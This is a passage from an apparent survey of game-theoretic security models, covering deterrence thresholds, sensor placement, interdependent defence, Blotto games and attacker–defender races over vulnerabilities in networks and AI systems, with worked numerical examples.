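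The result depends heavily on the exponential formula, in which each unit spent at the entrance reduces the chance of a break-in by the same proportion, without limit. If a firewall could stop at most 95% of attacks, for example, any money left after reaching that limit would be better spent inside.

Oruganti and colleagues apply the method to an attack on an industrial control system. With a budget of 5, the best plan spends about 1.5 on each of two entry points, 2.0 on access controls behind them, and almost nothing elsewhere, which gives an expected harm of 587. They compare this with a plan that spends 2.25 on each entry point, for which they report an expected harm of about 20,900, but that plan leaves a tenth of the budget unspent. Spending the whole budget on the entry points would give about 17,500 on the same inputs, still 30 times the expected harm under the best plan. They set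 the losses by their own judgement, so the ratio is only an illustration.

They also consider changes to the network itself. An extra system that the attacker has to break into can reduce harm if it is cheap to protect and a breach of it would cause little loss. A backup that offers a second path to the target generally increases harm, or at best leaves it about the same, even though it makes the system more reliable when equipment fails. Adding a new way in, such as a Bluetooth connection, always increases harm in their examples.

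### Sensors along many routes

Lin and colleagues place sensors on the links between locations, such as the corridors of a building. If $p_e$ is the probability that a sensor on link $e$ detects an intruder, the probability of getting through route $r$ undetected is

$$u_r = \prod_{e \in r} (1 - p_e)$$

Links without a sensor have $p_e = 0$. The defender can choose among three types of sensor, with these typical values in the experiments:

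| Sensitivity | Detection probability | False alarm probability | Cost | Load on the shared server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.0015 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.58 | 0.0035 | 1.20 | 0 |
| High | 0.76 | 0.0055 | 1.35 | 0.85 |

One medium-sensitivity sensor costs 1.20 and misses 42% of intruders, while two low-sensitivity sensors on the same route cost 1.50 and miss 49%. The high-sensitivity type costs only slightly more than the medium one, but it uses up server capacity. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of these sensors, reaching about 5.4% with ten. The defender has to keep cost, server load and false alarms within separate limits.

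If the attacker can see the sensors, finding the best route is easy. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the safest route for an intruder is the shortest path when each link has length $-\log(1-p_e)$, and ordinary route-planning software can find it. Choosing where to put the sensors is much harder. Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard even if all the sensors are perfect and identical and the only limit is their number.

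If the attacker knows only the probabilities, even finding the best route becomes hard. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, an intruder passes through two stages and chooses the left or right branch at each. A coin toss decides whether perfect sensors watch both left branches or both right branches, so each branch is covered half the time. Going left twice or right twice is safe half the time, and switching sides is never safe. If the branches were covered independently, every route would be safe a quarter of the time. As with defences that block transfers, the coverage of each link is not enough to calculate the result.

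#### What randomising gains

In Lin and colleagues' example with two routes and one perfect sensor, a fixed sensor gives the defender a payoff of −1 and the attacker a payoff of 3. Moving the sensor at random raises the defender's payoff to 0 and lowers the attacker's to 2. The defender's gain equals the attacker's loss here only by coincidence, because the players value the outcomes differently.

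There is an exact rule for cases where the defender's loss is always a fixed multiple, $\lambda$, of the attacker's gain:

$$D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{fixed}} = \lambda\,(A_{\text{fixed}} - A_{\text{random}})$$

$D$ and $A$ are the expected results for the defender and the attacker under the best random and best fixed placements. The three-site example is such a case, with $\lambda = 1$, so the attacker loses exactly the 10.9 that the defender saves by randomising. Lin and colleagues also prove that, in these cases, the defender does equally well whether or not the attacker knows the probabilities. The defender can therefore publish the probabilities and needs to keep only each day's placement secret.

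#### How well the algorithms work

Large networks are too hard to solve exactly, so Lin and colleagues developed an approximate method for fixed placements. It starts with the best sensor on every link, which usually exceeds the limits. It then downgrades or removes sensors, choosing the changes that reduce the excess most for the least loss of protection. Finally, it tries upgrades and swaps until none helps. They compared it with simpler methods in 3,500 cases small enough to solve exactly. The table gives each method's shortfall as a percentage of the range of possible results for the defender.

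| Method | Cases where it found the best result | Average shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrade, then try upgrades and swaps | 47.3% | 3.6% | 48.4% |
| Downgrade only | 23.1% | 8.7% | 75.5% |
| Start with no sensors and add them one at a time | 14.4% | 42.9% | 78.0% |

Adding sensors one at a time probably does so badly because the first sensor often achieves nothing. If two routes lead to the same target, an intruder takes the one without a sensor. The method stops when no single addition helps, so it may never add the second sensor, which would have made the first one useful.

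For random placements, Lin and colleagues solve a smaller game with a few promising placements and routes, then add more as they find them. When the attacker knew the probabilities, the defender's result differed from that of the full game by 0.43% on average and 4.3% at most across 500 cases. An attacker who considered only routes that are best against a single placement found the best route in only 54% of cases, because a route can be best on average without being best against any particular placement.

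The networks in these comparisons had at most eight locations. Exact solutions were unavailable for networks with ten locations, where the method for simultaneous choices finished every run on regular, diamond-shaped networks but only 87 of 100 runs on irregular ones. The experimental records also omit the baseline resource limits and the rule for generating payoffs, so other researchers could not reproduce the experiments from the report alone.

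## How capacity and aggression determine expected harm

A defender deciding how many monitors to buy needs to know how much harm each additional one would prevent. That depends on how many the defender already has and how readily the attacker strikes.

### Harm as monitors are added

In the three-site example, an attack on an undefended site does expected harm of 90 at A and 50 at B or C. Suppose again that monitors are perfect, and that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible and loses nothing by attacking. The table gives expected harm for each number of monitors.

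| Monitors | Best random placement, attacker knows only the coverage | Fixed placement that the attacker can see | Fixed placement, attack equally likely to enter at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 63.3 |
| 1 | 39.1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 19.6 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With random placement, the first monitor removes 50.9 of harm, and the second and third remove 19.6 each. The change comes at 0.444 monitors, meaning one monitor that is on duty 44% of the time, when B and C become worth attacking. Until then all the coverage goes to A, and each extra tenth of a monitor removes 9 of harm. From then on the defender has to make all three sites less attractive together. Reducing harm by 1 takes 1/90 of a monitor at A and 1/50 at each of B and C, or 0.051 in total, so a whole monitor removes only 19.6. With $m$ for the number of monitors, expected harm is

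$$h(m) = \begin{cases} 90(1-m) & \text{if } m \le 0.444 \\[4pt] \dfrac{3-m}{\frac{1}{90}+\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{50}} \approx 19.6\,(3-m) & \text{if } m \ge 0.444 \end{cases}$$

Each monitor after the kink removes less expected harm when there are more sites. With 20 sites like B instead of two, each one would remove only 2.4.

Monitors in fixed, visible positions reduce harm unevenly. The first reduces it by 40, the second by nothing, and the third by 50, because the attacker can strike any site that is still unguarded. A manager who approved monitors one at a time, judging each by its own effect, would stop after the first.

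These figures are for monitors that do not stop damage arriving from another site. If they did, expected harm with two monitors would be 16.7 instead of 19.6. An attack on A could then never spread, because the monitors would be at B and C whenever A was unguarded.

### How much capacity deters an attack

Now suppose each strike costs the attacker 20. Because the cost is the same at every site, it affects whether the attacker strikes but not which site is the best target, and the best coverages don't change. With two monitors, the best available strike is worth 19.6 to the attacker, which is less than the cost, so the attacker stays away and expected harm is zero. If a strike costs 9, the attacker strikes despite the two monitors, and expected harm is 19.6.

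To deter an attack on site $i$, the defender needs enough coverage there to make a strike worth no more than its cost, $k_i$. This means that $(1-x_i)H_i \le k_i$. Adding up the coverage needed at every site gives the general condition for deterrence:

$$m \;\ge\; \sum_i \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{k_i}{H_i}\right)$$

If the attacker values damage differently from the defender, the attacker's valuation replaces $H_i$.

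| Cost of a strike | Monitors needed to deter | Monitors needed if attacks could not spread from A |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.98 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 2.54 | 2.46 |
| 4.5 | 2.77 | 2.73 |

Interdependence makes little difference to the capacity needed against a very aggressive attacker, who would have to be deterred at every site anyway. Interdependence matters more when attacks are expensive, because at a cost of 50 or 60 an attacker would attack only if the attack could spread.

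Expected harm drops suddenly to zero when the defender crosses the threshold. If a strike costs 20, expected harm is still about 20 just below 1.98 monitors and zero just above it. This makes overestimating the attacker's costs dangerous. A defender who buys two monitors believing that a strike costs 20 will suffer expected harm of 19.6 if it actually costs 19.

Deterrence takes more monitors when they are imperfect, and it can become impossible. If each monitor stops 85% of the attacks it faces, deterring an attacker with a cost of 20 takes 2.33 monitors instead of 1.98. If the cost is 9 and each site can hold only one monitor, no number of these monitors is enough, because a strike on A is still worth 13.5 to the attacker even when a monitor is always there.

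*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) gives the single-site version of the condition. Attacking a defended opponent has a negative expected payoff when the probability of a successful defence exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the attack's cost to its benefit. In one of the paper's examples, the cost is 0.45 and the benefit is 1, so the threshold is 55%. The defence succeeds only 50% of the time, and attacking strategies dominate.

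In that model, each agent can both attack and defend, and agents copy others who do better. The threshold alone therefore does not determine the outcome, because an agent that saves money by going undefended is still worth attacking. Bashir and colleagues compared two populations, one where all agents meet each other and one where each agent meets only its four neighbours on a grid. On the grid, defenders formed clusters, and secure behaviour prevailed over a much wider range of costs and benefits. The network determines who meets whom, but damage does not spread along it.

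An attacker can also be more aggressive by making more attacks. Suppose it can strike two different sites on the same day and the damage adds up. Expected harm is then 140 with no monitors, 78.3 with one and 39.1 with two. The second strike increases harm when capacity is too low for deterrence, but it does not change the capacity needed to deter, because each strike still has to cover its own cost. Lowering the cost of an attack changes that threshold but not the harm below it.

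### Separate owners and cheaper attacks

The results are quite different when the sites have separate owners who choose at the same time as the attacker. In the equilibrium that Chan and colleagues derived, the attacker is indifferent about striking, so a strike on any site does expected harm of exactly $k$, the attacker's cost. The attacker strikes each site with that site's break-even probability. Multiplying the two and adding up over the sites gives

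$$\text{expected harm} = k \sum_i \frac{c_i}{p_i L_i}$$

as long as the sum, which is the total probability of a strike, is below 1.

If protecting a site costs 10, the sum is 0.6, so expected harm is 5.4 with an attack cost of 9. If the attack cost halves to 4.5, expected harm also halves, to 2.7, because the owners invest more and the attacker strikes no more often. The owners' spending rises from 25.4 to 27.7.

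The owners as a group are even slightly better off against the more aggressive attacker. Their combined spending and harm falls from 30.8 to 30.4. A's owner has an expected cost of 10 in both cases. The expected costs for B's and C's owners fall from 10.4 to 10.2 each, because A's owner protects it more often, so less damage spreads from A.

This depends on protection being cheap. If it costs 20, the break-even probabilities add up to 1.2, so the attacker always strikes somewhere, choosing A with probability 0.4 and B or C with probability 0.6. As in the earlier example where protection cost 30, B and C never invest, and A invests just often enough to make a strike there worth the same as one on B:

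$$90(1-x_A) - k = 50 - k$$

The attack cost appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out. When the cost falls from 9 to 4.5, A still invests with probability 0.444, expected harm is still 50 wherever the attacker strikes, and the owners still spend 8.9. Only the attacker's profit changes, rising from 41 to 45.5.

The switch between these two situations is abrupt. With an attack cost of 9, expected harm is 8.6 if protection costs 16 and 50 if it costs 17. Near that point, a small subsidy for protection could reduce expected harm more than a large change in the attacker's costs.

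A similar puzzle arises in the inspection game, a model of law enforcement in which citizens decide whether to break a rule and inspectors decide whether to check. Suppose a citizen gains 10 from a violation and faces a penalty of 50 if caught, while an inspection costs the inspector 1 and catching someone is worth 5. In equilibrium, citizens violate the rule 20% of the time and inspectors check 20% of the time. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate but leaves the violation rate at 20%, because each side's probability depends only on the other side's payoffs.

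In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) dispute that penalties are useless. They simulate limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers, so chance eventually eliminates one of the two behaviours in each group. Penalties that are high or barely above the gain from crime then tend to eliminate crime, while intermediate ones work worst. If inspectors are extremely rare, the outcome depends on how common crime was at the start, not on the penalty or the gain. The conclusion that cheaper attacks reduce harm is open to the same doubt, because it requires owners and attackers to settle at exactly the equilibrium probabilities.

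### Who commits, and whether capacity can grow

A single defender who commits to a plan and can buy more monitors behaves differently again. The table shows expected harm, with defence spending in brackets where it can vary.

| Defence | Attack cost 20 | Attack cost 9 | Attack cost 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One committed defender with two monitors | 0 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| One committed defender, monitors cost 10 each | 0 (19.8) | 0 (25.4) | 0 (27.7) |
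| One committed defender, monitors cost 20 each | 0 (39.6) | 0 (50.8) | 0 (55.4) |
| Separate owners, protection costs 10 per site | 12 (19.8) | 5.4 (25.4) | 2.7 (27.7) |
| Separate owners, protection costs 20 per site | 50 (8.9) | 50 (8.9) | 50 (8.9) |

When the attack cost falls from 20 to 9, harm to the defender with two monitors rises from 0 to 19.6 because that defender cannot respond. Harm to separate owners with cheap protection falls from 12 to 5.4 because they respond by investing more.

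At a price of 10, the committed defender and the separate owners spend the same amount, because both buy just enough protection to make the attacker indifferent. The committed defender suffers no harm because the attacker sees the coverage and stays away, but the separate owners would stop investing if no attacks occurred.

A committed defender may still find deterrence too expensive. With monitors at 20 each, the alternative is to buy 0.444 of a monitor, place it at A and accept expected harm of 50, for a total cost of 58.9. Deterrence is cheaper as long as the attack cost is above about 1.1. Below that point, the defender stops deterring attacks and expected harm jumps from 0 to 50.

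Capacity can also run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods and faces an opponent who can count them. The model could apply to the theft of nuclear material over several visits. If there are two periods and one inspection, and the penalty equals the gain from a successful violation, the inspector should use the inspection in the first period only one time in three, because using it then leaves the second period free for a violation.

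If the inspector can commit to this schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as an inspection remains. Without commitment, some violations happen earlier. Commitment does not deter violations after the last inspection has been used, so in this case a violation still occurs one time in three. The deterrence thresholds for the three sites assume that the defender's monitors are available again every day.

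### Budgets on both sides

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players divide fixed budgets among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. Unspent budget is worth nothing in the game, so an attacker has no reason to hold back. The General Lotto version is easier to solve because each player has to stay within the budget only on average.

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the solution for a system that fails if the attacker wins at any one of its $n$ sites. If the defender's budget is $X$ and the attacker's is $Y$, the probability of a breach is

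$$\begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{X}{2nY} & \text{if } X < nY \\[8pt] \dfrac{nY}{2X} & \text{if } X \ge nY \end{cases}$$

| Defender's budget as a multiple of the attacker's | One site | Three sites | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 3 | 17% | 50% | 85% |
| 10 | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| 30 | 1.7% | 5% | 17% |

A defender of $n$ sites loses more than half the time if its budget is less than $n$ times the attacker's. Doubling the attacker's budget has the same effect as doubling the number of sites or halving the defender's budget.

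The defender's best strategy is to draw a random amount and commit it to every site, while the attacker commits everything to one site chosen at random. Suppose there are three sites, and the defender has 6 units of resources and the attacker has 1. The defender draws an amount between 0 and 4 and commits it to each site, which uses 6 units on average. The attacker commits nothing half the time. The other half, the attacker draws an amount between 0 and 4 and commits it all to one site, for an overall average of 1 unit. When the attacker strikes, each side is equally likely to have drawn the larger amount, so the overall probability of a breach is a quarter.

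The defender must spend as much at each of three sites as the attacker spends at one. If each site counted separately and the players competed for as many as possible, equal budgets would give each player half the total value, regardless of the number of sites. The weakest-link version is an extreme form of interdependence, in which every site is an equally good way in and any breach is a complete loss. In the three-site example, by contrast, an attack on B damages only B.

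No budget brings the probability of a breach to zero in this game. Nor does deterrence become complete when both sides pay for what they use, as Pal, Bluestein and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal and Deployable Gaming Operation to Defend IT/OT Networks*, assume. They argue that neither side in a real conflict knows the other's budget. In their model of industrial networks, the contest turns on how much each side values the system. If the system needs all $n$ sites, the defender has the advantage when

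$$\frac{v_D}{n\,v_A} \ge 1$$

where $v_D$ is what keeping the system secure is worth to the defender and $v_A$ is what a breach is worth to the attacker. The attacker's expected profit is then zero.

An attacker who earns zero profit can still cause harm. With three sites, a defender's value of 600 and an attacker's value of 100, the ratio is 2. The attacker stays away half the time but still breaches the system a quarter of the time, as in the Lotto example.

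Backups improve the ratio when several sites can do the same job and the attacker has to defeat all of them. A group of $n_j$ such sites adds only $1/n_j$ to the denominator, so replacing one of three essential sites with an interchangeable pair lowers the denominator from 3 to 2.5. Pal and colleagues therefore recommend fewer single points of failure and more redundancy. Oruganti and colleagues found that a backup generally increased harm, but their backup gave the intruder a second path to the target, and the intruder had to defeat only one.

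### Finding weaknesses before the attacker does

Majumdar and Chavan model discovery and repair as a race between an attacker and the defender of an AI system. The defender finds and fixes a weakness at rate $m$. The attacker chooses a search effort, $a$, and finds the weakness at rate $ra$. The attacker therefore wins the race with probability

$$\frac{ra}{ra+m}$$

After a successful attack, the defender repairs the system at rate $\mu$, so the compromise lasts $1/\mu$ on average. The attacker gains $v$ per unit of time that the system is compromised and loses $c_A$ per unit of search effort.

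The first small unit of effort brings the attacker an expected gain of $vr/(m\mu)$. If that is no more than $c_A$, searching is not worthwhile. The attacker therefore stays away when

$$m\mu \;\ge\; \theta, \qquad \theta = \frac{vr}{c_A}$$

Because the condition depends on the product, fast repair can make up for slow discovery. Below the threshold, the probability of compromise is $1-\sqrt{m\mu/\theta}$.

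In the main numerical example, both rates start at 1 and $\theta$ is 4, so the attacker wins half the time. Doubling both rates or quadrupling either one would deter the attacker completely. Better discovery can at first make the attacker work harder. Raising $m$ from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's optimal effort from 0.75 to 1, although the probability of compromise still falls from 75% to 50%.

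How much the defender should spend depends on the price of each capability. With a loss of 8 per unit of compromise time, the example gives these regimes:

| Price of one more unit of discovery or repair | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Discovery at least 2 and repair at least 6 | Buy nothing and accept the attacks |
| Discovery at most 1, or repair at most 0.25 | Buy enough to deter the attacker |
| Anything else | Buy some of one or both and accept fewer or shorter compromises |

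Suppose discovery costs 1.5 per unit and repair costs 2. The defender's best plan raises discovery slightly, to 1.089, and repair to 1.633. The attacker still succeeds with probability 1/3, and the expected compromise time is 0.204, down from 0.5 with no extra investment. Spending and losses total 3.03. Full deterrence would cost 3.43 and doing nothing would cost 4, so the defender does best to tolerate some attacks.

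If repair cost 5 instead of 2, the probability of compromise would still be 1/3, but the expected compromise time would be 0.32. As long as the defender buys both capabilities, cheaper repair shortens compromises without making them rarer, so counting incidents alone would not reveal the benefit.

Majumdar and Chavan also vary the attacker's costs, with the cost of discovery set at 0.6 and that of repair at 1.2. They compare a defender who can improve both discovery and repair with one who can improve only discovery.

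| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Compromise time, both improved | Compromise time, discovery only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

At an attack cost of 0.6, both defenders deter the attacker, but the one who can improve repair spends 2.58 to do it, while the other spends 3.40. At an attack cost of 4 or more, the starting rates are enough to deter the attacker. Cheaper attacks increase harm here even though capacity can grow, because once attacks are cheap enough, a committed defender no longer finds deterrence worth its cost. When separate owners invested against an attacker they could not observe, cheaper attacks reduced harm as long as protection was cheap.

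The race concerns one weakness at a time. For a fixed list of possible attacks, Majumdar and Chavan prove that testing eventually covers all of them if every uncovered attack always has some minimum chance of being found, repairs work, and later updates do not undo the repairs. With 1,000 attacks and at least a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 1,152 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of covering them all.

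The defender can stop all known attacks much sooner if each repair blocks a whole family of them. If each round finds one of 100 equally likely attacks and each repair blocks only that attack, stopping all 100 takes about 519 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a family, it takes about 29. But if new kinds of attack keep appearing, for instance because an AI system accepts longer conversations, there may always be some attack that still works, even though the defender eventually stops each one.

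#### If the system is connected to others

The race has no transfers, and adding them would weaken the case for deterrence when the affected systems have separate owners. A breach that spreads is worth more to the attacker, which raises $\theta$. In the three-site example, the attacker gains 90 from a successful strike on A, but A's owner loses only 50, a ratio of 1.8. In the main example of the race, deterring the attacker through discovery is worthwhile for the defender if discovery costs at most 1 per unit. If the attacker's gain rose by a factor of 1.8 and the owner's loss stayed the same, this limit would fall to 0.56. A single owner of all the affected systems would count the extra losses too, so the limit would stay at 1.

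#### When both sides get the same tools

If a new tool doubles the speed at which attacker and defender both find weaknesses, $r$ and $m$ both double, and neither the deterrence condition nor the probability of compromise changes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the release of new AI systems. In its model, public release starts a race in which both sides get faster but neither gains an advantage, whereas a temporary lead for defenders improves welfare.

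idw's *Running with the Red Queen* (2026), a German science news service's report on research of this kind, quotes Christoph Landolt of the research centre CISPA on how fast attackers have become. According to figures he cites from a tracking website, the time from the disclosure of a vulnerability to an attack fell from about 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. Landolt wants developers to release new AI models in stages, so that software vendors can use them before criminals do.

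### When defence raises the attacker's return

In most of these models, the attacker's tools work equally well whatever the defender has installed. In *The Adversarial Discount*, by contrast, investing in AI both strengthens attacks and helps the attacker evade existing defences. The evasion benefit is zero against a defender who has no defences, and it grows as the defender adds them.

If the defender invests $d$ in AI and the attacker invests $a$, the probability of a breach is

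$$q = \frac{q_0\,h(a)}{q_0\,h(a) + (1-q_0)\bigl(1+\delta(a)\,d\bigr)}$$

Here $q_0$ is the probability when neither side uses AI. The function $h$ measures how much AI strengthens attacks, and $\delta$ measures the effectiveness of each unit of defence, which falls as the attacker adapts.

As a hypothetical example, suppose attacks succeed half the time when neither side uses AI. The attacker's first units of AI strengthen attacks at a rate of 0.5 per unit and erode the defence at a rate of 2 per unit. One unit of defence has an initial effectiveness of 1.

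| Defender's investment | Breach probability before the attacker uses AI | Rate at which the attacker's first AI spending raises it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Raising the defender's investment from 0 to 2 nearly triples the attacker's return on AI. A much larger investment reduces that return again, because attacks are then very unlikely to succeed. For any given level of attacker investment, more defence still makes a breach less likely. But a moderate defence may prompt the attacker to spend more, in which case the defence achieves less than the defender expected.

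At low levels of defence, the return rises only if the erosion rate is greater than the strengthening rate multiplied by $(1-2q_0)$, where $q_0$ is the initial probability that an attack succeeds. If attacks initially succeed half the time, any erosion is enough. If they succeed one time in ten, the erosion rate must exceed 0.8 times the strengthening rate.

In the paper's simulations, a moderate defence leads the attacker to abandon AI if erosion is weak. With intermediate erosion, the attacker's best investment first rises and then falls as the defender spends more. With strong erosion, both sides settle at high spending. If attackers had to pay a fixed cost to start using AI, a larger defence could lead them to adopt it, though the paper argues that this cost is now close to zero.

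#### Many ways into one organisation

The basic model has a single *attack surface*, or way in. With $N$ of them, a fixed team of analysts has less attention for each. How much this matters depends on how far a warning on one surface helps the defender detect attacks on the others. The paper compares the effect of the attacker's first unit of AI with the effect of the defender's. When attention divides equally among the surfaces, this ratio is proportional to

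$$\frac{N}{1+\gamma(N-1)}$$

where $\gamma$ is 0 if warnings are useful only where they arise and 1 if they are equally useful everywhere. With ten surfaces and no sharing of warnings, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times what it would be with one surface. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it is 1.8 times as large, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is the same.

Additional surfaces increase the total risk even when $\gamma$ is 1. If each surface has an independent 5% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 5% with one surface and about 40% with ten. The paper describes the attacker's advantage from additional surfaces as completely neutralised when $\gamma$ is 1, but this is true only of the ratio.

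Sharing warnings can also change the kind of attack. A campaign across several surfaces leaves more traces for the defender to connect, so an attacker may switch to a simpler attack on one surface. The paper shows that this switch happens at a threshold, assuming that complex attacks are worthwhile when the defender connects none of the traces and not worthwhile when the defender connects all of them. An attacker with a great deal to gain, such as a state targeting infrastructure, would probably keep attacking with simpler methods.

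#### Many organisations

In the formal model, one defender owns all the surfaces, and a breach at one does not spread to another. The paper does not derive an equilibrium for several organisations, but it argues on economic grounds that each would overspend on defences that push attackers elsewhere. Each would also do too little to share warnings, since most of the benefit from sharing goes to others.

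Shared warnings would also do little against some kinds of transfer. When an attacker compromises a software supplier and the supplier's customers receive the malicious code automatically, their detection systems cannot stop the initial spread and can only limit what the attacker does next.

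## Where the numbers in the models come from

To calculate expected harm, a modeller must specify the losses, the costs of attack and defence, the direct and transfer risks, the shape of the network and the attacker's aims. Researchers often take the network from real data and invent most of the rest.

### What researchers could measure

Losses leave records in company accounts, insurance claims and payment data. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) review several studies that use such records. Eisenbach and colleagues, whom they cite, estimated in 2022 that an attack on the five most active banks in the US wholesale payment system would affect about a third of the system's payments by value. Aldasoro and colleagues found that cyber losses have heavy tails, which means a few enormous events can make up much of the total. A short record may contain none of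 those events, so its average can be far too low.

Defence costs are easier to estimate, since defenders know what they pay for guards, scanners and software. The amount of protection this spending provides is harder to estimate, and Oruganti and colleagues represent it with one parameter for each location.

Defenders can estimate direct risk by paying testers to attack them. In the TIBER-EU and CBEST schemes, testers use intelligence about real attackers to attack financial firms. Such a test shows how often one team succeeds, but a more skilled or patient attacker may do better.

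To measure transfer risk, researchers have to trace an attack from one site to the next. Crosignani and colleagues traced the effects of the NotPetya cyberattack from firm to firm along supply chains. Most models instead use a stand-in, such as the number of passengers changing planes. The number of values needed also grows quickly with the number of sites. In *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025), a site is harder to compromise if its neighbours support it. The model needs four probabilities of compromise for each site, covering each combination of defended or undefended and full or no support. It also needs a weight for each site's influence on every other. Ten sites could require 40 probabilities and 90 weights.

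Network maps are the easiest input to take from the real world. But a map of flights or Internet connections shows only where an attack could travel, so the modeller still has to decide how likely that is.

Attackers' costs and aims are the hardest inputs to observe. Data on past attacks don't cover people who have not yet attacked. In most models, the modeller assumes an aim, such as doing as much damage as possible, and picks a value for the cost.

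| Work | Measured | Chosen by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Ortiz | Passenger transfers among 122 airlines | Direct risk, cost-to-loss ratio |
| Letchford and Vorobeychik | Internet map, payments among 66 US banks | Chance that a link passes on damage |
| Chan and colleagues | Internet map | Losses, costs, all risks, attacker's aim |
| Lou and colleagues | Layout of parts of three power networks | Spread probabilities |
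| Majumdar and Chavan | None | All rates, prices and losses, in illustrative units |
| Nagaraj and Lee | None | All values, including a generated network of 200 firms |

### Simulated attacks on the Internet

The simulations by Chan and colleagues show how much can depend on the chosen values. The network is a March 2010 map of the Internet's autonomous systems, which are networks each run by one operator, such as an Internet provider. The map has 27,106 sites and 100,402 directed links. The other inputs come from formulas, with $U$ set to 0.5 in a "fixed" version of the game and drawn at random between 0 and 1 in the others.

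| Input | Formula | Value in the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at a site | $10^8 + 10^9U$ | 600 million |
| Cost of protecting it | $10^5 + 10^6U$ | 600,000 |
| Chance that protection misses a transferred attack | $U/20$ | 0.025 |
| Direct risk plus all transfer risks from a site | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cost of an attack | $10^6$ | 1 million |

In the fixed version, a site with no outgoing links has a direct risk of 0.9. A site with outgoing links has a direct risk of about 0.67, and the remaining 0.23 is divided among its neighbours, with better-connected neighbours receiving more.

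In every run of the fixed version, the search found an exact equilibrium in which no site invested. The attacker divided the probability of a single attack almost evenly among about 1,000 sites, most of them with few or no outgoing links. The other sites faced a very small chance of attack in some runs and none in others.

This result follows from the cost-to-loss ratio of 0.001, which makes protection worth buying only if it removes a risk of more than about one in a thousand. The attack causes damage with probability 0.9, so if it is equally likely to hit any of 1,000 sites with no outgoing links, each site faces a risk of 0.0009. Each site's expected loss is then 540,000, which is less than the 600,000 cost of protection. With 900 such sites the two amounts would be equal, and with 800 the expected loss would be 675,000, so the sites would buy protection.

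All sites have the same loss and the same total risk, so an attack on any unprotected site is worth 539 million after costs. The attacker is therefore willing to spread the attack this thinly, and any pattern of attack that leaves every site's risk too low to justify protection is an equilibrium. Sites without outgoing links probably suit the attacker because attacks on well-connected sites would add up to a larger risk at neighbours that many sites link to, and those neighbours would then invest in protection.

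The invented attack cost does not affect this result as long as it is below 540 million. The price of protection matters much more. If it were a tenth as high, the attacker would have to spread the risk over about 9,000 sites to keep them all from investing.

Protecting every site would also cost the sites as a group about 16.3 billion, 30 times the 540 million in harm expected if none were protected.

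#### Results at different levels of accuracy

In the random versions, some sites are more valuable than others, so the attacker prefers some targets and some sites invest. If cost and loss are drawn separately at random, the cost-to-loss ratio can range from about 0.0001 to 0.011. Discouraging investment would take about 9,900 equally attractive targets at the low end of that range and about 80 at the high end.

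Chan and colleagues looked for approximate equilibria with tolerances from 0.009 down to 0.001. At the looser tolerances, the attacker concentrated on fewer sites, and most sites invested either almost always or almost never. As the tolerance tightened, the attacker targeted more sites, the highest probability of attack at any one site fell, and more sites invested about half the time.

*Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* (2017) examines one random version at a tolerance of 0.005. The attacker targeted 402 sites and ignored the other 26,704. A site's number of links was not strongly related to its probability of being attacked or of investing. At tighter tolerances, the targets had more links on average, though this average began to level off at the tightest tolerances.

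A tolerance of 0.005 is about five times the typical price of protection, so it is too loose to show which sites should invest. A site that nobody will attack could always pay for protection and still count as being in equilibrium. Some of the investment in these results may therefore be left over from the search's random starting values.

### An attacker without reliable data

Nagaraj and Lee give a more general result about under-investment, for firms that can infect one another through chains of any length. Each firm chooses a level of prevention, $c_i$, between 0 and 1, at a cost of $\kappa c_i^2/2$. A firm's *reach* counts every path along which an infection could travel from it, with longer paths counting for less:

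$$z_i = 1 + t\,(\text{one-step paths}) + t^2\,(\text{two-step paths}) + \dots$$

Here $t$ is the strength of contagion along each link. If each firm has a baseline attack rate of $\lambda_0$ and loses $w$ in an attack, a joint planner would choose

$$c_i = \frac{w\lambda_0}{\kappa}\, z_i$$

A firm acting alone uses the same formula but counts only the paths that lead back to itself, so it invests too little if it can infect others. If $t$ is 0.2 in the three-site example, A's reach is 1.4, and the planner wants 40% more prevention at A than A's owner would choose. B and C cannot infect anyone, so their owners already choose the right amount.

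Each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so these firms cannot tip one another into investing as Kunreuther and Heal's airlines can. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend a compulsory minimum investment that is higher for firms with greater reach. In their generated network of 200 firms with an average of six outgoing links each, setting the minimum at the planner's level reduces expected harm by 39.1%.

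In this result every firm faces the same baseline rate of attack, whereas elsewhere in the monograph the attacker chooses among firms. Nagaraj and Lee call the attacker who chooses "the new uncalibrated object". They do not know this attacker's aims or costs, or how much AI adds to its abilities.

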